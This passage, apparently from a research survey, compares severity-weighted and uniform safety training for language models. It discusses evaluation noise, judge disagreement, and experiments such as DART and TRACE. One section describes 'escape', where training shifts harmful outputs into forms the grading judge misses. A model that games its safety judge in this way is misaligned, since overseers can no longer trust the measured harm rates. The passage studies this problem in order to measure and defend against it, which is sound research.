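Reporting every severity level also makes a false positive more likely. With five independent measures and no real difference, the chance that at least one reaches 5% significance is 23%. The software library *evalci* (2026) corrects for this across all the comparisons between models, including those a user might have left out. Naming the main measure before training starts also helps the developer avoid this problem.

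### Scores that change between runs

Larsen tested four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, sampling 20 responses to each at various temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the overall result for its prompt 92.5% of the time. Larsen recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, and ten when pooling several temperatures.

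The instability also varied by topic. For the same Llama model, 89% of copyright prompts had unstable results, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts did. One error bar for the whole test set could therefore be too narrow for some severity levels and too wide for others.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise from a model's varying answers to the same prompt from the noise due to the choice of prompts. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces only the first. Comparing two models prompt by prompt reduces the second, because similar models tend to do poorly on the same prompts. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, two models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant if the analysis ignores this pairing and uses one answer per problem. With pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough.

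If severe failures are spread thinly over many prompts, averaging over extra answers to each prompt helps measure them almost as much as adding new prompts does, but if a few prompts cause most of the failures, the developer needs more prompts.

Neither remedy removes the variation between training runs. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B five times, changing only the random seed. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A single weighted run and a single uniform run could therefore differ by nine points because of the seed alone.

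Suppose the failure rate has a standard deviation of one percentage point across seeds. With five runs of each method, the two averages must differ by about 1.5 points for the difference to be statistically significant, however many prompts the developer uses. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models.

A simple check is to compare two sets of uniform runs that differ only in their seeds, so any difference in their results must be due to chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar test on two samples from the same model. It also cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

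### A different judge for evaluation

A developer should not evaluate a model with the judge used to train it, because training can move harm into forms that the judge misses. Lee and colleagues call this effect escape. Using the same judge for both runs does not necessarily cancel the error. If severity weighting causes more escape than uniform suppression, the weighted model will look better than it is.

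If the same judge sets the training weights and sorts the test results by severity, a harm that it wrongly labels severe gets extra weight in training and then counts as severe in the test. Weighting will then appear to reduce severe failures even if the truly severe ones are just as frequent.

False alarms distort the comparison most when the harm is rare. Suppose a judge catches every severe failure but also flags 2% of safe responses. If severity weighting halves the true failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only from about 3.0% to 2.5%, so a 50% reduction looks like 16%. A developer who knows the judge's rates of false alarms and missed failures can correct for this, but estimating those rates requires human labels and adds uncertainty.

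Two reasonable judge models can label the same outputs differently. Larsen gave Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku the same instructions, and their labels matched 89.1% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.62. Changing the judge moved the share of unstable prompts for Llama 3.1 8B from 32% to 27%. Larsen used Claude for comparisons between models because it comes from a different family than any of them, which reduces the risk that the judge favours models from its own family.

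Wu and colleagues also tried graders from different developers. OpenAI's models still performed best when Claude and Gemini were the graders, so a grader's bias towards its own developer's models does not explain that result. Severe labels need particular care. Wu and colleagues call them "inherently noisy" and count a harm as severe only if all three physicians rate it severe. Otherwise, they move it down a level.

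Since severe failures are few, people can review all of them, along with a sample of the responses the judge passed, without knowing which run produced each response.

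## What the direct comparisons found

Few experiments compare severity weighting with equal weighting, and none of those described here meets all the conditions for a fair comparison. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test in safety training. It repaired a model's harmful outputs with severity-weighted data and with unweighted data, then counted the remaining failures at each severity level.

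### The DART experiment

The model reads a question about demographic groups and decides whether a correct answer depends on a real difference between them. For example, a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education, so the model should answer yes. An employer should not consider ethnicity when hiring a software engineer, so the answer should be no. The model also writes a short explanation, which Pan and colleagues checked for harm.

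Llama-3-8B-Instruct started at 39.0% accuracy, partly because it answered yes far too often. The researchers fine-tuned it on explanations that another model, DeepSeek-Chat, generated for 4,800 training questions. Accuracy rose to 68.2%, but many explanations became more harmful. In one illustration, the explanation changed from a statement that hiring should depend on qualifications to a claim that Catholics have superior moral understanding.

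Pan and colleagues compared the explanations from before and after fine-tuning on 1,624 test questions. They used a toxicity classifier to find explanations that had become more toxic, then had DeepSeek-Chat judge which of these were actually more harmful and how badly. This produced 435 cases, of which 283 were severe, 121 moderate and 31 mild. None reached the extreme level, which covers slurs, threats and graphic stereotypes.

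"Severe" has a much lower threshold here than in most safety policies. It includes normalizing bias, adding a stereotype, or missing a harm that the original model pointed out. In one case rated severe, the question was which religious group in Afghanistan had the stronger claim to asylum. The explanation said that answering required knowledge of documented persecution, and the judge objected that it lacked the original model's ethical caution. The experiment therefore tests severity weighting over a narrow range of harms.

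To repair the model, Pan and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat write a safer explanation for each of the 435 cases. They then continued fine-tuning the model on these explanations and the original 4,800. The weighted version counted mild cases once, moderate ones twice and severe ones three times, while the uniform version counted every case once.

| Severity | Before repair | After uniform repair | After weighted repair |
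|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 283 | 102 | 71 |
| Moderate | 121 | 39 | 34 |
| Mild | 31 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 435 | 151 | 119 |

Weighted repair left fewer severe cases, fewer severe and moderate cases combined, and fewer cases in total. It therefore does better no matter how much worse a severe case is than a mild one. Its accuracy was also slightly higher (68.8% versus 68.2%).

### More repair data, not just a different mix

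Total cases fell by about a fifth, which suggests that the weighted run also received more safety training. In the earlier worked example, moving a fixed amount of effort from mild to severe harms increased the total number of failures.

The training procedure supports the same conclusion. Pan and colleagues duplicated examples according to their weights and do not describe reducing the total afterwards. That procedure would give the weighted run 1,122 repair examples and the uniform run 435. The last column shows a control they do not report, in which every case gets the same number of copies but the total matches the weighted run's.

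| Severity | Copies in uniform run | Copies in weighted run | Copies with equal weights and matched total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 283 | 849 | 730 |
| Moderate | 121 | 242 | 312 |
| Mild | 31 | 31 | 80 |
| Total | 435 | 1,122 | 1,122 |

The weighted run had three times as many copies of severe cases as the uniform run, but only 16% more than the matched control would have. That gap is small because almost two thirds of the cases were severe, which left few copies at other severity levels to replace with severe ones. Including the original 4,800 examples, the weighted run also had 13% more training data than the uniform run, and therefore about 13% more updates.

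This also explains how moderate cases could improve even though their share of the repair data fell from 27.8% to 21.6%. The number of copies of moderate cases doubled, so transfer from severe cases isn't needed to explain the improvement. The improvement is only five cases, so it may be due to chance.

The evidence that severity weighting weakened the suppression of mild harms is even weaker. Pan and colleagues describe a trade-off, but the results differed by only four cases, and both runs trained on the same 31 mild examples. Had the runs used the same total number of training examples, weighting would have cut the copies of mild cases from 80 to 31. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how much weighting weakens the suppression of mild harms when the amount of training is fixed.

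If the cases are independent, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for severe cases less than 1% of the time (Fisher's exact test). For the moderate and mild cases, chance alone would produce gaps as large as those observed more than 40% of the time.

### Testing on the repaired prompts

Pan and colleagues trained the model on safe explanations for the 435 prompts taken from the test set, then counted how many of the same prompts still produced harmful explanations. Over three epochs, the model saw the safe explanation for each severe prompt nine times in the weighted run and three times in the uniform run. Some of the weighted run's advantage could come from memorizing the new explanations.

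The researchers acknowledge that they deliberately repaired test prompts. They defend the design by pointing out that the model also improved on the 1,189 test questions that needed no repair. But repair raised overall accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, so nearly all of that improvement came from the earlier fine-tuning.

Further tests on 280 open-ended questions and four outside safety benchmarks with 5,920 prompts compare the model repaired with weighting to the original model, not to the uniformly repaired one. So do the replications on four other models, which use only weighted repair. None of these tests shows whether the advantage of weighting carries over to new prompts.

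Pan and colleagues also don't report repeated seeds for the comparison. They ran the weighted method on five splits of the data, which left between 116 and 127 cases (standard deviation 4.3). The gap of 32 cases between weighted and uniform repair is much larger than that spread, but the next set of results makes it less clear how much the runs would vary.

### What label errors do to the advantage

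Pan and colleagues changed some of the severity labels and repeated the weighted repair.

| Labels changed | Cases remaining | Advantage over uniform repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 32 |
| 20% set at random | 131 | 20 |
| 40% set at random | 146 | 5 |
| 40% raised one level | 138 | 13 |
| 40% lowered one level | 134 | 17 |

With 40% of the labels set at random, the method still removed about two thirds of the 435 cases. However, its advantage over uniform repair fell from 32 cases to five, and its accuracy was 68.1%, slightly below the uniform run. Their conclusion that the method is robust to moderate label noise is therefore fair for the repair process as a whole, but not for the benefit from weighting.

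The labels contained many errors even before the random changes. In a sample of 200 prompts, human annotators confirmed 84.5% of the cases that the judge flagged. For cases the annotators considered harmful, the judge's severity level matched theirs 68.6% of the time. The judge's most common error was to label a moderate case severe.

The same results suggest that extra repair data does not explain the whole advantage. Most of the advantage disappeared when 40% of the labels were set at random, even though roughly 1,000 to 1,100 repair examples would have remained. This test is a partial version of the shuffled-weights control described in the previous section, and it is the best evidence in the study that the severity labels themselves helped.

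The other rows are harder to explain. When Pan and colleagues raised 40% of the labels by one level, no case lost any copies. The total number of copies rose to about 1,300, and severe cases still made up about three quarters of it. Even so, 19 more cases remained than with the original labels. Pan and colleagues suggest that the higher weights wasted updates on less severe cases, but the mix hardly changed. Alternatively, results may vary more between runs than the five data splits suggest, which would make the 32-case gap much less reliable. But changing more labels left more cases every time, so the pattern is not obviously random. Running more seeds would help settle the question.

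### Who counts the harm

DeepSeek-Chat wrote the safe explanations, assigned the severity levels that set the weights, and judged the repaired model. Training may have taught the model to write explanations that DeepSeek-Chat rates highly. When Pan and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge in the audit, the repaired model had almost the same accuracy and toxicity. But they do not report a comparison of weighted and uniform runs judged by GPT-4, so this does not show that the advantage of weighting holds with a different judge.

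The published screening rule also does not account for all 435 cases. It requires the toxicity score to rise by more than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 95% of the fine-tuned model's explanations scored below about 0.00013, so at most about 80 could have passed. Perhaps the audit used a different scale, or the judge also reviewed explanations that the classifier had not selected.

Pan and colleagues also varied this threshold, which changes how selective the repair is. With the strictest setting, they targeted only 126 cases, 82% of them severe, and 71 (56%) remained after the repair. With the standard setting, 27% of 435 cases remained. The strict setting may have selected harder cases, and it probably used much less repair data. Still, the result doesn't support dropping the milder cases altogether.

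A penalty that grew with toxicity did worse than a separate repair step. Pan and colleagues added the toxicity score to the loss during the initial fine-tuning, and accuracy was only 50.8%. A larger penalty made the explanations less toxic but reduced accuracy further. The task requires the model to discuss sensitive differences between groups, and the penalty seems to have discouraged this. The experiment did not test an equal penalty for every harmful explanation, so it cannot show whether scaling the penalty with toxicity helped.

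### Weighting edits instead of training samples

*TRACE* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related choice in a method that edits the model's internal activations while it writes, without changing its parameters. The method first sorts activations into 800 recurring patterns, called concepts, and scores each one based on how often the training responses that contain it are harmful. If the model's current activation matches a harmful concept, the method rotates the activation in the direction from that concept towards the nearest benign one.

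The size of the edit depends on the concept's score. For a harmful concept $h$, the method rotates the activation by a fraction $\lambda g_h$ of the angle to its target direction, where

$$g_h = \frac{s_h}{\max_j s_j}.$$

Here $s_h$ is the concept's score and $\lambda$ is the overall strength. In the uniform version, $g_h = 1$ for every harmful concept.

The weight roughly reflects the method's confidence that a response is harmful. The score does not measure severity, so a concept that appears only in mildly insulting responses can score higher than one that appears both in weapon instructions and in harmless chemistry lessons.

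Garg and colleagues compared the versions on Qwen3-8B at $\lambda = 0.5$, using 400 prompts from each of two datasets, WildGuard and S-Eval. Half of the prompts from each dataset had originally drawn harmful responses and half had drawn safe ones. Uniform edits reduced attack success much further but damaged more of the safe responses. A response counted as damaged if it newly failed a basic check of text quality, so this does not measure over-refusal.

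Because $g_h$ is never above 1, setting it to 1 strengthens the edit for every harmful concept below that maximum, so the two versions also differ in total edit strength. A separate test of the weighted version at $\lambda = 1$ allows a fairer comparison.

| Dataset | Edit | Attack success | Safe responses damaged, of 200 | Increase in improbability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Weighted, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 41.0% | 10 | 0.64 |
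| WildGuard | Uniform, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 17.0% | 30 | 0.92 |
| WildGuard | Weighted, $\lambda = 1$ | 21.0% | 17 | 0.92 |
| S-Eval | Weighted, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 10.0% | 13 | 0.58 |
| S-Eval | Uniform, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 2.0% | 49 | 0.98 |
| S-Eval | Weighted, $\lambda = 1$ | 3.0% | 37 | 1.16 |

The last column shows how much the text's probability under the unedited model fell on the prompts that had drawn harmful responses. A large drop suggests less natural writing.

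Most of the difference in attack success disappears at the higher strength. It shrinks from 24 percentage points to 4 on WildGuard, and from 8 to 1 on S-Eval. The weighted version still damages fewer safe responses, by 13 and 12, but these gaps could be due to chance. On S-Eval, its responses to harmful prompts are also less natural than those from uniform edits.

Garg and colleagues kept the weighted version because uniform edits caused too much repetition and damaged too many safe responses. This is reasonable at a fixed $\lambda$, but the two versions look much more alike when their overall effects are similar. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in attack success may come from garbled text, and the uniform responses were more repetitive on both datasets.

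### Weights and margins in preference training

Outside safety, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with three versions that add a severity weight, a severity margin or both. The task is to describe the movements of a person's limbs, and severity measures how wrong a description is.

The weight alone raised the main accuracy score by 0.25 points for Qwen2.5, 0.27 for Qwen3 and 1.08 for LLaVA-2. The margin alone raised it by 1.16, 0.41 and 1.86 points, respectively. Weighting did not reliably improve the other measures. For example, Qwen2.5 covered the sequence of movements slightly less well with the weight than with ordinary DPO.

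The stronger result for margins fits the earlier calculation, in which a margin still affected well-separated pairs after the effect of a weight had faded. Combining margins and weights worked best on all three models. For Qwen3, the combination added 3.40 points, five times the sum of the separate gains. This is surprising enough that the runs should be repeated.

None of the four versions gives every pair the same margin, so the test does not separate the benefit of grading the margin by severity from the benefit of having a margin. For example, *Beyond Seeing* (2026), which concerns false descriptions of images, limits a severity score $S$ to the range from 0 to 3 and sets the margin to $\lambda S/3$. At any given gap, every pair with a positive score gets a stronger push than in ordinary DPO, and the rest get the same push. A fair baseline would give every pair the same margin, equal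 to the average of the severity-based margins.

*Beyond Seeing* also describes an older method that multiplies only the log-probability of the rejected response by its severity score. This changes how strongly training lowers the probability of the rejected response relative to how strongly it raises that of the preferred one. A comparison with ordinary DPO would therefore measure the effect of changing that balance as well as the effect of severity.

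### Varying the mix of safety examples

Two experiments vary which harms the safety examples cover, without regard to severity. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) adds a small number of safety examples during fine-tuning to keep the model safe. With 150 examples spread across categories of harm, the model's average harmfulness score was 1.32, compared with 1.48 for 150 random examples and 2.37 without any. With 1,000 examples, the score was 0.53 when they were spread across categories and 0.57 when they were random.

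Both versions use the same number of safety examples, so extra data cannot explain the difference, but the difference is small. On a second benchmark with 150 examples, attack success was 23.4% for the spread-out examples and 27.4% for the random ones, but the random result had an error of 3.7 points. If the benefit is real, severity weighting could lose some of it by concentrating a small dataset on a few categories.

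*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) comes closer to a null result. Its method uses the gradient from safety examples to stop other fine-tuning from undoing a model's safety training. Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell greatly whether the gradient came from one example about a single type of harm, one general example, or a varied batch of 64. This suggests that different types of harm share much of the same safety mechanism.

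This agrees with earlier evidence from Orgad and colleagues that different harms depend on overlapping parameters. If the parameters for mild and severe harms overlap as much, the mix of severity levels may matter little, at least for preserving safety that a model already has. But this experiment, like theirs, compares types of harm rather than levels of severity.

### Grading by probability

In reinforcement learning experiments by Lee and colleagues, rounding the judge's probability to 0 or 1 increased the harm that the judge missed. The increase was concentrated on medical and mental health prompts, where missed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. Lee and colleagues recommend using the probability directly, but this would still penalize an insult more than weapon instructions if the judge gave the insult a higher probability of being harmful.

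The table sets the main tests in this section beside three comparisons from earlier sections.

| Source | Design | Result | Main confound or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Repair examples copied by severity or used once each | 71 severe cases left with weighting, 102 without; 14 and 10 mild | About 2.6 times as much repair data with weighting; tested on repaired prompts |
| Garg and colleagues | Activation edits scaled by a concept's score or applied at full strength | Uniform edits lower attack success but damage more safe responses | Uniform edits are stronger overall; the score is not severity |
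| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | DPO with a severity weight, a severity margin, both or neither | Small gains from the weight, larger ones from the margin | No constant-margin baseline; not a safety task |
| Lee and colleagues | Reward equal to a probability of safety or rounded to 0 or 1 | Less missed harm with the probability | Grades likelihood of harm, not severity |
| Chang and colleagues | Loss weighted by how serious an error is in air traffic control | 58.4% of instructions fully correct, compared with 39.6% | May shift effort away from formatting; not harmful outputs |
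| Chittepu and colleagues | Cost constraint with equal or tail-heavy weights | Tail-heavy versions do modestly better on HarmBench | Learned costs without severity grades; one small model |
| OpenAI | Safe-completion training or refusal training | Remaining failures are less severe | The whole training method changes |
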